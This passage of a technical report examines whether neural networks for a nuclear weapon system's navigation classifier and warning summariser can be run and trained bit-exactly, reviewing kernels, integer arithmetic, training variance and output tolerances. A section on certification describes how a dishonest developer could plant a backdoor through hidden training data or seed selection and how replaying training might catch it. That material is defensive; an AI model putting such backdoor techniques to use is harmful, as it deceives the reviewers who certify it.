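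Bit-exactness can still help engineers detect a fault. If two processors of the same type run the navigation classifier on the same reading, their outputs should match in every bit, and any mismatch means something has gone wrong. Without bit-exactness, engineers would have to allow a margin for rounding, and they could miss a fault whose effect was smaller than that margin. The comparison cannot catch an error that both processors share, such as a compiler bug or a flaw in the chip's design. Engineers often guard against shared errors by using two different types of processor, but those may round differently even when both work properly.

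## Can inference be made bit-exact, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to make a shared language model repeatable is to have its server handle one request at a time. The batch size then never changes, and ordinary kernels add the numbers in the same order on every run. Gond and colleagues reject this option for commercial servers because it severely cuts the number of tokens they can produce. A headquarters where a few officers use the warning summariser might accept the lower output and buy more GPUs. Its engineers would also have to stop the server from reusing saved text and from dividing long prompts differently when memory runs short.

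Companies with many users need batching, so most researchers try to keep it. Some teams rewrite the kernels so that the batch no longer affects the order of addition. Others keep the existing kernels and control the shape of the batches that reach them.

### Kernels that always add in one order

Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels. Only three operations in a typical language model contain reductions, so only those three needed new versions.

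Normalisation keeps the numbers in each row at a steady size by dividing them by their root mean square, which requires a sum of squares. The batch-invariant kernel assigns each row to a single core, even if that leaves other cores idle.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiled one kernel with one tile size and used it for every batch, without split-K. A GPU's matrix circuits work on blocks of numbers, and the order of addition can change with the block size, so the programmer has to fix that size too. If a block has room for 256 rows and the batch has only 32, most of the computation is wasted.

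Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens. There may be thousands of these, and a single core would take a long time to add them, so kernels split each sum into parts. Ordinary kernels vary the number of parts with the load, but Thinking Machines fixed their size. With 1,000 earlier tokens and a size of 256, there are always three full parts and one of 232, however busy the GPU is. The program also stores new tokens alongside saved ones before the kernel starts, so each sum is split at the same places whether or not the server had saved part of the text.

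In the test that gave 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and one with batch-invariant kernels, every request was "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and every answer was 1,000 tokens long. The ordinary kernels' answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace. 992 answers gave "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

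In a separate speed test, Thinking Machines used a model with 8 billion weights on one GPU to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with ordinary kernels.

Other measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Thinking Machines' matrix kernel was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library in its own test. Gond and colleagues found its top speed 63% lower on an H100, partly because it did not use that chip's newer features. They also tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used server program, which produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. *CoRun* reports a loss of up to 74% for much larger models on vLLM, another server program.

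Much of this loss may be due to unfinished engineering. DeepSeek (2026) built batch-invariant kernels for DeepSeek-V4, a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, and calls their overhead minimal, though it gives no overall figure. It wrote two kernels for attention. One keeps each sum on a single core, which is efficient while there is enough work for every core. The other spreads a sum over several cores when little work remains, but adds in the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's library with its own and mostly gave up split-K. It reports speeds that match or beat split-K in most major cases.

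### Gaps in the production software

vLLM and SGLang now offer modes meant to give repeatable answers. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes by changing one thing at a time and comparing every bit of the logits. The table shows the share of comparisons that matched in vLLM's batch-invariant mode with one common attention kernel.

| What changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
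| The batch | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| The size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Whether the model processed a token while reading or while writing | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Whether the server had saved part of the text | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

A certifier who had tested this mode only with Llama would have found nothing wrong. Qin and colleagues describe the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs, since a developer may intend a mode to handle only some kinds of variation. That defence is reasonable for the lower three rows, but the top row shows that a mode called batch-invariant was not batch-invariant for one of the two models.

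Their own server, Vosti, comes with computer-checked proofs. One covers the scheduler and the saved text, and shows that a request's logits depend only on that request's tokens, provided the kernels behave as specified. A separate program checks the kernels' source code and proves that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order whether a request arrives alone or in a batch. Vosti also matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated replies 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's normal mode.

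The proofs assume that the compiler translates the kernels correctly, so an Air Force reviewer would still have to examine the machine code. They also show only that the answer is the same each time. Qin and colleagues point out that a server could meet their definition of determinism and still compute the wrong logits.

### Changing the number of GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, each computing part of every long sum. Changing the number of GPUs regroups the additions, even with batch-invariant kernels. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran models on competition mathematics problems in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. On the AIME'24 problems, a model with 8 billion weights gave 12 different answers per problem with ordinary kernels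 and an average of almost eight with batch-invariant ones.

Their solution is to add the parts in a fixed tree. Suppose a sum has eight parts, *a* to *h*. The program always groups them like this:

((*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*)) + ((*e* + *f*) + (*g* + *h*))

One GPU can do the whole calculation, two can each compute half, or four can each compute one of the innermost pairs. The grouping is the same in every case, so the rounding is too. The proof requires the number of GPUs to be a power of two because a number like three could not divide the tree evenly.

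With these kernels, each model gave the same answer to a given problem in every configuration tested. On four GPUs, responses took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary BF16 kernels, including the time added by batch invariance. Zhang and colleagues repeated the accuracy tests on two types of GPU but compared configurations only within each type, so the tests do not show that both types gave the same bits.

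When memory was short, vLLM split prompts in ways the researchers could not control, and the answers varied from run to run. For their largest model on one pair of GPUs, they had to make the server handle one request at a time.

### Controlling the shape of the batch

In most ordinary kernels, the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch, not its contents. A server can therefore use fast kernels and still get repeatable results if it controls the batch shape.

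LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens quickly in whatever batch is available and checks them afterwards. Suppose the server has confirmed token A, and the fast run has added B, C and D. The server runs all four through the model together to find which token the model would produce after each, which takes much less time than generating them again one by one. If the results are B, C, D and E, the server keeps the fast tokens and adds E. If the model produces X after B, the server keeps B and X, discards C and D, and continues from X. Every check covers the same number of tokens, so its floating-point additions always happen in the same order. The server also replaces the intermediate values saved during the fast run, because their rounding could affect later tokens.

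Only requests that need repeatable answers have to go through this check. When one request in 11 needed them, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 in SGLang's normal mode. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11 requests and produced only 415 tokens a second. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens in any of eight workloads. However, the number of recomputations can change from run to run, so LLM-42 produces the same text each time but not necessarily through the same sequence of steps. The Air Force's ban on non-deterministic execution sequences could therefore exclude LLM-42 from software that the ban covers, even though its outputs are bit-exact.

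*CoRun* describes a system that fixes the shape in advance. The server processes each prompt alone, then generates replies in batches of a fixed size, 256 in the main tests, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties random numbers to each request, so a request gets the same draws wherever it is in the batch. The system produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With only one active request, though, it was slower than that mode when the batch was padded to more than 64 places. The warning summariser would need a much smaller fixed batch if it had only a few users.

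Each model's determinism test covered 32 prompts, with replies of at most eight tokens. The tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. Comparing probabilities can reveal differences too small to change a token, but replies this short are weak evidence that long summaries would also match.

When every request needed a repeatable answer, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, but *CoRun* reports that it was slower than batch-invariant kernels. The teams used different models and loads, and each result favours the team's own system. In the *CoRun* tests, LLM-42 discarded 18% of fast tokens for a model with 8 billion weights and 45% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The higher figure may arise because a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. If so, LLM-42 would be less suitable for a summariser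 that uses a mixture-of-experts model.

### Higher precision and different chips

Yuan and colleagues tried to make rounding differences too small to matter. Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and expands each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of one reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged between configurations, compared with over 90% in BF16. Yuan and colleagues give two figures for full FP32 on these problems, 2.2% and the 5.8% quoted earlier, so the rates are approximate.

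LayerCast guarantees nothing, because the order of addition can still change and two logits can be as close as the number format allows.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested LayerCast's matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with identical inputs on each chip. They tried seven combinations of matrix shape and number format, and none gave the same bits on all three chips. When two chips gave different outputs, 88% to 99% of the individual results differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the scale of the outputs.

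Their own kernels, called ReproFuse, gave identical bits on all three chips in all seven cases. ReproFuse uses the ordinary fused multiply-add instruction, whose result is defined to the last bit by IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. It avoids the GPU's matrix circuits because their internal rounding differs between generations and Nvidia does not document it. The order of addition depends only on the matrix dimensions. The team also chose all the kernel settings in advance. When they searched automatically for the fastest settings, the search made the same choice on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one chip changed the choice for one of the nine.

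Ordinary instructions do arithmetic more slowly than the matrix circuits, but a GPU generating a reply spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. ReproFuse fetches the weights in 16-bit form and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It does not cover attention, normalisation or the choice of tokens, so it cannot yet guarantee that a complete model produces the same bits on different chips.

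Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's software put the current date into every prompt, so tests run on different days had different inputs. This made GPUs appear to differ on up to 37.6% of prompts, although the hardware was not responsible.

The table shows which changes each method allows without altering the output bits.

| Method | Batch size | Number of GPUs | Chip | Library version | Reported speed |
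|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines) | Yes | No | No | No | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Tree-based kernels (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for powers of two | Not shown | Not shown | 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | Within 3% of normal when one request in 11 needs it |
| DeepSeek-V4 kernels (DeepSeek) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Minimal" overhead |
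| Fixed-size batches (*CoRun*) | Yes | No | No | No | 15% to 324% more tokens than batch-invariant mode |
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | No, but fewer answers change | No, but fewer answers change | No, but fewer answers change | No | Slower than ReproFuse |
| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | Yes, up to 64 when writing | Not tested | Yes, for matrix multiplication on three chips | Not tested | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

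A programme office can deal with most of the remaining gaps by freezing the software and the number of GPUs, but it can't ensure that the same chips will stay available. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes another method based on fixed batches, treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment with its own guarantee.

### A small network on one processor

The navigation classifier needs none of these methods to give the same bits on every run, and developers can generate its code automatically. In 2022, researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and their partners described ACETONE, a tool that turns a trained network into plain C code for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. The code's structure is simple enough for analysts to calculate the longest time it could take to run. The group later added faster routines for networks that process images. A faster routine may add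 numbers in a different order, so developers need to choose a routine before certification and keep it.

If the classifier has three layers of 32 inputs, as in the earlier example, it has 2,112 weights, and the generated program could be a few dozen lines of C and a table of numbers. Reviewers could read all the code, but they would have to check the table separately because a generator may write the weights as decimal text. An FP32 number can need nine significant digits to convert back to the same bits. If the generator wrote only six, the program would contain a slightly different network from the one the developers had trained.

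Code this simple can also give the same bits on a new processor, for the same reason that ReproFuse can. IEEE 754 defines the result of every addition and multiplication, and the classifier otherwise needs only comparisons. The developers must tell the compiler not to fuse multiplications with additions and not to rearrange sums for vector instructions. They must also check that both processors handle extremely small numbers the same way, since some processors replace them with zero to save time. A network that used exponentials would need its own routine for them, because the versions in standard libraries can differ in the last digits.

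Designers can also build the network as a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic they can configure after manufacture. In 2018, Duarte and colleagues described hls4ml, a tool for doing this that they designed for particle detectors, which must keep or discard the data from a collision within a few millionths of a second. In such a circuit, the connections between the adders can fix the order of addition. The Air Force's reviewers would check that the circuit was logically equivalent to its source code. But many FPGAs store their configuration in memory cells, so a particle of radiation can change the circuit as well as the data passing through it.

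### Whole-number arithmetic

Integer addition avoids the problem because it involves no rounding. The sum is the same in any order, provided the running total always fits in the space reserved for it.

Engineers can prove that it fits. In a typical integer network, the weights and inputs are 8-bit numbers between −128 and 127, so no product is larger than 128 × 128, or 16,384. A 32-bit running total can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. A sum of *n* products therefore always fits if

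*n* × 16,384 ≤ 2,147,483,647

This is true for sums of up to 131,071 products. Each of the classifier's sums has only 32, so the proof covers every possible input.

The order matters again if the total can saturate, which means that the processor holds it at the largest allowed value instead of letting it go higher. With a limit of 127, the same three numbers can give two results:

(100 + 50) − 60 = 127 − 60 = 67

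100 + (50 − 60) = 100 − 10 = 90

Even a neural network that uses only integers could give different outputs on two generations of Intel chip if its library used whichever instruction was available. One Intel vector instruction adds two products of 8-bit integers and caps the sum at 32,767, although the true sum can be as high as 64,770. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that adds the products directly to a 32-bit total, which avoids this cap.

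After each layer, the program also has to scale the sum back down to 8 bits, and two programs might round 2.5 differently. Developers can avoid this by scaling with integer arithmetic and specifying how to round. To multiply 1,234 by about 0.0117, for example, the program can multiply it by 767 and divide by 65,536. The result is about 14.4, which any processor that follows the same rule will round to 14.

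Converting a network from FP32 to 8-bit integers usually changes its logits far more than reordering a sum would. But developers make that change once, before certification, so analysts can test the integer network that will be in the weapon. The developers also need a rule for exact ties, which are more common when the logits have fewer possible values. For the navigation classifier, a tie should probably be reported as "suspect", because wrongly reporting "consistent" is the more dangerous error.

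Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's Raspberry Pi experiment supports using integers. In FP32, switching between two sets of kernels changed the output bits for every image. With 8-bit integers, according to their title, the choice of kernels no longer affected the output.

Storing only the weights as integers does not have this benefit, because the sums are still in floating point. The compressed models that varied between identical runs in Cankaya's tests stored only their weights as integers. Researchers have also built language models that use integers throughout. One of them, I-BERT (Kim and colleagues, 2021), replaces even exponentials and square roots with integer approximations, but it is far smaller than the models that could serve as a warning summariser.

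Data compression with neural networks already required exact agreement between machines. In *Integer Networks for Data Compression with Latent-Variable Models* (2019), Ballé, Johnston and Minnen studied systems in which the sender and the receiver of an image each run a network to predict the next piece of data. The sender divides a line into segments according to the predicted probabilities and sends a number that falls in the correct segment. Suppose the sender puts the boundary between two segments at 0.5000 and sends 0.49995, but the receiver puts the boundary at 0.4999. The receiver then picks the wrong segment. The receiver's later predictions depend on that mistake, so the rest of the image may be unreadable.

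Ballé and colleagues found that floating-point networks could fail in this way when the sender and the receiver used different hardware. They switched to integer arithmetic in the network that predicted the probabilities, which then gave the same predictions on every platform they tested. The network that turned the decoded data into pixels could still use floating-point numbers, because a tiny error there would only change a colour slightly. The developers of a weapon system could similarly use integers in the classifier and floating-point arithmetic in software that only displays its results.

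### What each component can have

In the table below, the classifier runs as plain C code in either number format. The summariser uses batch-invariant kernels or fixed-size batches, with frozen software and no atomic additions.

| Property | Classifier in FP32 | Classifier in integers | Warning summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same stored file | Yes, with a hash check | Yes, with a hash check | Yes, with a hash check |
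| The same result when rebuilt | Yes for the code, but not necessarily for the weights | Yes for the code, but not necessarily for the weights | Possible for the code, but not necessarily for the weights |
| Run-to-run determinism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch invariance | Yes, since it takes one reading at a time | Yes, since it takes one reading at a time | Yes, if tests or proofs cover the particular model |
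| Cross-platform reproducibility | Yes, if the compiler and both chips follow the same rules | Yes, if no total saturates and the rounding rule is fixed | No, except for parts of the model on some chips |
| Predictability on untested inputs | No | No | No |

The integer version is easier to move to a new processor because a reviewer can rely mainly on a written rounding rule and the one-line proof that no sum overflows. For the FP32 version, the reviewer has to check the compiler's settings and how each chip handles unusual numbers. In both cases, the old and new processors should produce identical outputs for every recorded sensor reading, and a single differing bit would show that something was wrong.

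## Does it matter that training is hard to repeat exactly?

A developer can run the navigation classifier bit-exactly once its weights exist, and still be unable to produce the same weights a second time. Training is a long chain of small corrections, each starting from the result of the last. In outline, the computer

1. runs the network on a batch of examples (the forward pass);
2. works back through the layers to find the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error would rise with each weight (the backward pass);
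3. subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, then repeats the process with the next batch.

Some of the variation is deliberate. Developers start from random weights, shuffle the examples, and often alter them at random, for instance by flipping or cropping images. Fixing the random seed repeats these choices only if every machine turns the seed into the same numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed.

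The remaining differences come from rounding. Atomic additions are more common in the backward pass than in inference. DeepSeek explains that its conventional attention kernel used them to add up gradients for earlier tokens. Large training runs also divide each batch among many chips, which then combine their gradients. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that communication software sets the order of these additions based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the layout of their network.

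### How a rounding difference grows

Suppose two runs differ by δ in one weight. Their gradients for that weight then differ by about *c* × δ, where *c* is the curvature of the error at that point. If each update subtracts η times the gradient, the difference after one update is

(1 − η*c*) × δ

Where the error curves upwards, *c* is positive and a small η brings the runs together, but where it curves downwards, *c* is negative and the runs move apart. If η*c* stayed at −0.01, the difference would grow by 1% per update, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would become about 0.2 after 2,000 updates. In real training, the curvature keeps changing. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially, so the formula explains why differences can grow but does not predict how fast.

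In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The only change between runs was the last bit of one starting weight, about the smallest difference possible. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%. One-bit changes didn't alter any test predictions in networks with no hidden layers, whose error surface is a simple bowl. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

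### Equal accuracy, different answers

Networks with nearly the same accuracy can still classify many images differently. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of variation, holding the others fixed. On average, two networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, whether the researchers varied the starting weights, the data order, the augmentation or only the rounding in Nvidia's cuDNN library. Changing a single bit led to 10.6% disagreement. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of images, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. The disagreement between these networks was therefore more than half the maximum possible, although their accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points.

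In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed every seed and trained a larger classifier repeatedly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Rounding alone made two runs disagree on 14.68% of the images. When they controlled the rounding and varied the seeds instead, two runs disagreed on 14.89%. In another test, on Google's TPU chips, they put an entire training set of 50,000 images into one batch, so that shuffling the images should have had no mathematical effect. The networks still disagreed, because shuffling changed the order in which the chip added the gradients.

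The variation was greatest for rare cases. In a collection of celebrity photographs, men with the attribute the network had to detect made up only 0.8% of the training examples. The rate at which the network missed the attribute varied 4.6 times as much between training runs for men as for the whole collection. Retraining might likewise change the navigation classifier most on readings from jammed sensors.

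Newer experiments with language models show the same gap between accuracy and agreement. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model, each with a different seed. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular task. The table compares their results for yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) with those of the image experiments.

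| Experiment | What varied | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Answers that differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | One bit | About 90% | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| ImageNet (Summers and Dinneen) | One bit | About 72% | 0.09 | 20.6% |
| Handwritten digits (Summers and Dinneen) | One bit | About 99% | 0.035 | 0.30% |
| ImageNet (Zhuang and colleagues) | Rounding only | 76.6% | 0.05 | 14.68% |
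| BoolQ (Zhou and colleagues) | Seed | 85.05% | 0.24 | 5.2% |

The last column depends heavily on the task, and the only way to find out where a navigation classifier would fall is to train it several times. Agreement on yes-or-no questions is also inflated by chance, since two models guessing at random would agree half the time. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty language-model training runs, therefore uses a score that removes the agreement expected by chance.

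*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) argues that much of the variation in test accuracy between training runs is harmless. The networks score differently on a finite test set but would perform almost equally well over all the inputs the set represents, although one large language model was an exception. A second run is therefore unlikely to produce a worse network overall, but it may produce one that fails on a particular dangerous reading that the certified network handled correctly.

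Kwok and colleagues tested how the effect of a small change depends on when in training it is made. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly and trained both with identical data and arithmetic. Changing a single weight at the start reliably made the two diverge, but the same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of the training. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found that runs kept identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, with a source of randomness allowed to vary only after that, differed nearly as much as runs in which it varied from the start. The results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made one change, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end. A developer who controls randomness for only the first few hours of a run would therefore do little to make the result repeatable.

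### What exact training takes

To get identical results from repeated runs on one set-up, developers need to replace every operation whose order can vary. DeepSeek gives each GPU core its own memory for attention gradients, then adds the cores' totals in a fixed order. In mixture-of-experts layers, where several GPUs send data to the same place, it fixes the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sender a separate area. DeepSeek wanted repeatable runs mainly for debugging, because engineers can replay a sudden jump in the error and look for its cause.

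PyTorch's deterministic mode can help smaller developers. As Yang and colleagues explain, it uses repeatable operations where they exist and otherwise stops with an error, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. The overhead varies greatly. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, deterministic training took between 1.01 and 2.11 times the normal GPU time for ten common image networks, and up to 7.46 times for one unfavourable design on an old chip. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for a current training system.

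Getting the same weights on different hardware requires specifying the arithmetic completely. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, describe a Microsoft library that rounds every basic operation correctly and fixes the order of every sum. It also fixes the form of each formula, because computing (*x* − *m*)/*s* × *w* by dividing first, for example, can round differently from calculating *w*/*s* first. The library supports only FP32, and Xie and colleagues call the slowdown mild without giving a measurement. The project's code page limits it to academic and non-production purposes.

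In the largest such run, Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs for about a month. Anyone can replay a step of the training on a single Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. Training was 5.2 times slower than with standard software on the same machines. An earlier version of their library, described in *Verde* (2025), handled only one GPU per machine. Donaghy and colleagues forbid fused multiply-add instructions, whereas Xie and colleagues allow them, so the two libraries could produce different weights from the same data and training recipe. Anyone who promises reproducible weights therefore has to say whether they allow these instructions.

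Rhyner and colleagues reduce the overhead by using a 4-bit number format. Its values are small multiples of a shared power of two, so a sum of products behaves like a sum of whole numbers. An FP32 running total has room for 24 binary digits. If the products' absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ in the shared unit, no addition rounds, and adding the products in any order gives the same bits. This condition held for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results they examined. Their software checks the condition and recomputes the remaining results exactly. Two hundred training steps gave identical weights on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, with an overhead of 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs. Donaghy and colleagues' run was much longer, at roughly 81,000 steps.

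*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem". Its evidence is mainly about inference, but the training results now support the claim as well.

### Must anyone be able to regenerate the weights?

A programme office could argue that certification does not require exactly repeatable training. The developer freezes the weights before the analysts begin, every missile carries an exact copy, and the analysts examine only those weights. Training again might produce a different network, but that network would not be in the missiles.

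This is a good way to meet the rule that the fielded configuration must match the certified one, but it does not address the risk of sabotage. Reviewers of ordinary software guard against sabotage by recompiling the source code. Reviewers of a neural network would need to regenerate its weights from the training data, the training program and the seed. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could show them clean data and deliver a network trained on something else.

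Retraining the network approximately is a poor substitute for repeating the training exactly. If reviewers retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier and compared it with the delivered one on 10,000 test images, they should expect about 1,060 disagreements even if the developer was honest. A backdoor, which makes a network give a chosen answer when a particular pattern appears in the input, might add no disagreements if none of the test images contained the pattern.

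If training can be repeated exactly, a single differing bit is evidence that something is wrong, whether sabotage or a bug. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) notes that the major training frameworks contain hundreds of bugs, and that variation between runs can make them very hard to detect. Reviewers who can compare every step can find the first one that differs and look for the fault there.

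Checking only a sample of steps is much weaker. If a developer added undisclosed data to one step, reviewers who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of catching it. With 100 altered steps, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and they want many volunteers to check the whole run between them.

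Even a complete replay proves only that the declared data and procedure produced the weights. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the declared data remain. A backdoor would also remain if the developer had hidden its examples in that data. A developer could also train with a thousand different seeds and deliver a network with a convenient flaw, and reviewers would reproduce that network exactly. If training began from someone else's pretrained weights, a replay would not show how those weights were made.

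Recompiling source code shows that the delivered program came from the code the reviewers read, so their review counts as evidence about that program. It does not show that the code is harmless. Regenerating a network from its training data has the same use and the same limit, so it is only as useful as the inspection of that data. Training data is harder to inspect than code. An expert can read a few thousand lines of C and understand what they do, but someone who reads a million sensor recordings might not find the ten that were planted.

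Computing time is hardly an objection to making the navigation classifier's training repeatable. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so 100 passes through a million readings with 2,112 weights would take about 1.3 trillion operations. One processor core, always adding in the same order, could do that in under an hour. NSCCA reviewers would therefore have good reason to ask for reproducible weights, and the developer would have little excuse for not providing them.

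The warning summariser is different because no review team could afford to repeat its training. DeepSeek, for example, trained its latest models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, is also hard to repeat because changing one token in an answer changes the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that one program usually generates the answers while another, with a different arrangement of GPUs, recalculates their probabilities. Their tree-based kernels made the two programs agree exactly, but an outside team would still need the developer's data and computing power to repeat the training. So reviewers would probably have to accept weights of uncertain origin and limit what the model can affect.

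### Retraining after a fix

Suppose engineers find that the classifier wrongly outputs "consistent" for a certain kind of jammed signal. In ordinary software, they might correct one function, show that the rest of the program was unchanged, and focus their tests on the code that uses it. A network has no comparable boundary, because it uses the same weights for many inputs.

Training a network to correct one verdict can change others, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the gap between "consistent" and "suspect" is 0.08*x*₁ + 0.07*x*₂, where a positive gap means "consistent". The reading (1, 1) has a gap of 0.15, but the engineers want it to be "suspect". One training update lowers both weights by 0.1, which makes the gap −0.05 and corrects the error. But the same update lowers the gap for the reading (1, 0) from 0.08 to −0.02, so a reading that was correctly "consistent" becomes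 "suspect".

Retraining from scratch with a few added examples could change far more. The additions alter the early batches, and the one-bit experiments suggest that even a tiny early change can lead to a different network. Of the 18,000 verdicts in half an hour of flight, 54 would change at the rate for handwritten digits and about 1,900 at the rate for CIFAR-10. Exact training would not prevent these changes, but it would assure the engineers that they came from the new examples and not from rounding.

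Fine-tuning the certified weights on the new examples is probably safer. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable. But they compared two fine-tuned copies with each other, so their measurements don't show how much either copy differs from the original. Engineers can run the old and new classifiers on every recorded reading and list the classifications that changed, but they can't do this for readings nobody has recorded. A programme office that wanted a smaller retest could leave the weights alone and add a rule in ordinary code that reports "suspect" for the troublesome signals, since reviewers could work out exactly which readings the rule affects.

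## Can a certifier accept outputs that are close but not identical?

Civil aviation engineers already accept small differences between a trained network and its copy on an aircraft, at least where a failure would have limited consequences. The Air Force's software manual calls for comparing programs rather than outputs, so it neither sets nor forbids a tolerance for output differences. If a programme office moved the navigation classifier to a new processor, reviewers would have to decide whether a logit of 4.1000004 instead of 4.1000000 counted as the same behaviour.

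### The case for a tolerance

Engineers accept measured error almost everywhere else. A drawing may give a steel shaft's diameter as 20 millimetres, plus or minus 0.01, and an inspector passes any shaft within that range because the designer has already worked out that it will fit.

Sensor noise is also a reason to accept small differences in the classifier's outputs. Suppose noise changes each input by 0.1%. Rounding a number to FP32 changes it by at most 0.000006%, about 17,000 times less. The classifier will hardly ever receive the same reading twice, so a verdict that depended on the last digit of a sum would already depend on noise. If small differences in the outputs leave every verdict unchanged, requiring exact equality is stricter than necessary for safety.

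A shaft that is 0.001 millimetres too thick is only slightly tight, but a change in the gap between two logits from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses the network's decision. A tiny difference in the output can also come from a more serious fault than rounding, such as a wrong weight that has little effect on the inputs tested. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance and justify it.

### Deriving the number

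Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work it out from what the network has to achieve. They are engineers at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, and one of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. Its average error must not exceed 0.07, in the network's own units, and the trained network's average error is 0.053. For any input,

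|copy − truth| ≤ |trained network − truth| + |copy − trained network|

A copy whose outputs never differ from the trained network's by more than 0.017 will therefore still meet the requirement. The team did similar calculations for seven other measures of accuracy, and the strictest allowed a difference of at most 0.008.

They then ran several copies on 4,288 test inputs. In FP32 on an embedded processor, the largest difference was 0.0000007, less than one ten-thousandth of the limit. FP16 and 16-bit integers also passed. BF16 failed, with differences of up to 0.02.

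This is a much better basis for a tolerance than an arbitrary round number, but it has two weaknesses. First, testing finds the largest difference only among the inputs tested, and Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may not be enough. Second, the requirements are mostly averages, such as accuracy for a classifier. If the requirement is 99% and the trained network scores 99.5%, the method permits a copy that gets another 0.5% of verdicts wrong, which is 90 of the 18,000 readings in half an hour of flight. All 90 could be wrong "consistent" verdicts, so a nuclear certifier would need a separate and much tighter requirement for those.

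The same paper ranks descriptions of a network by how much of the arithmetic they fix:

1. the formula alone, in ordinary real numbers;
2. the number formats as well, and what happens when a result is out of range;
3. the order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials;
4. the hardware instructions and rounding, including any fused multiply-add.

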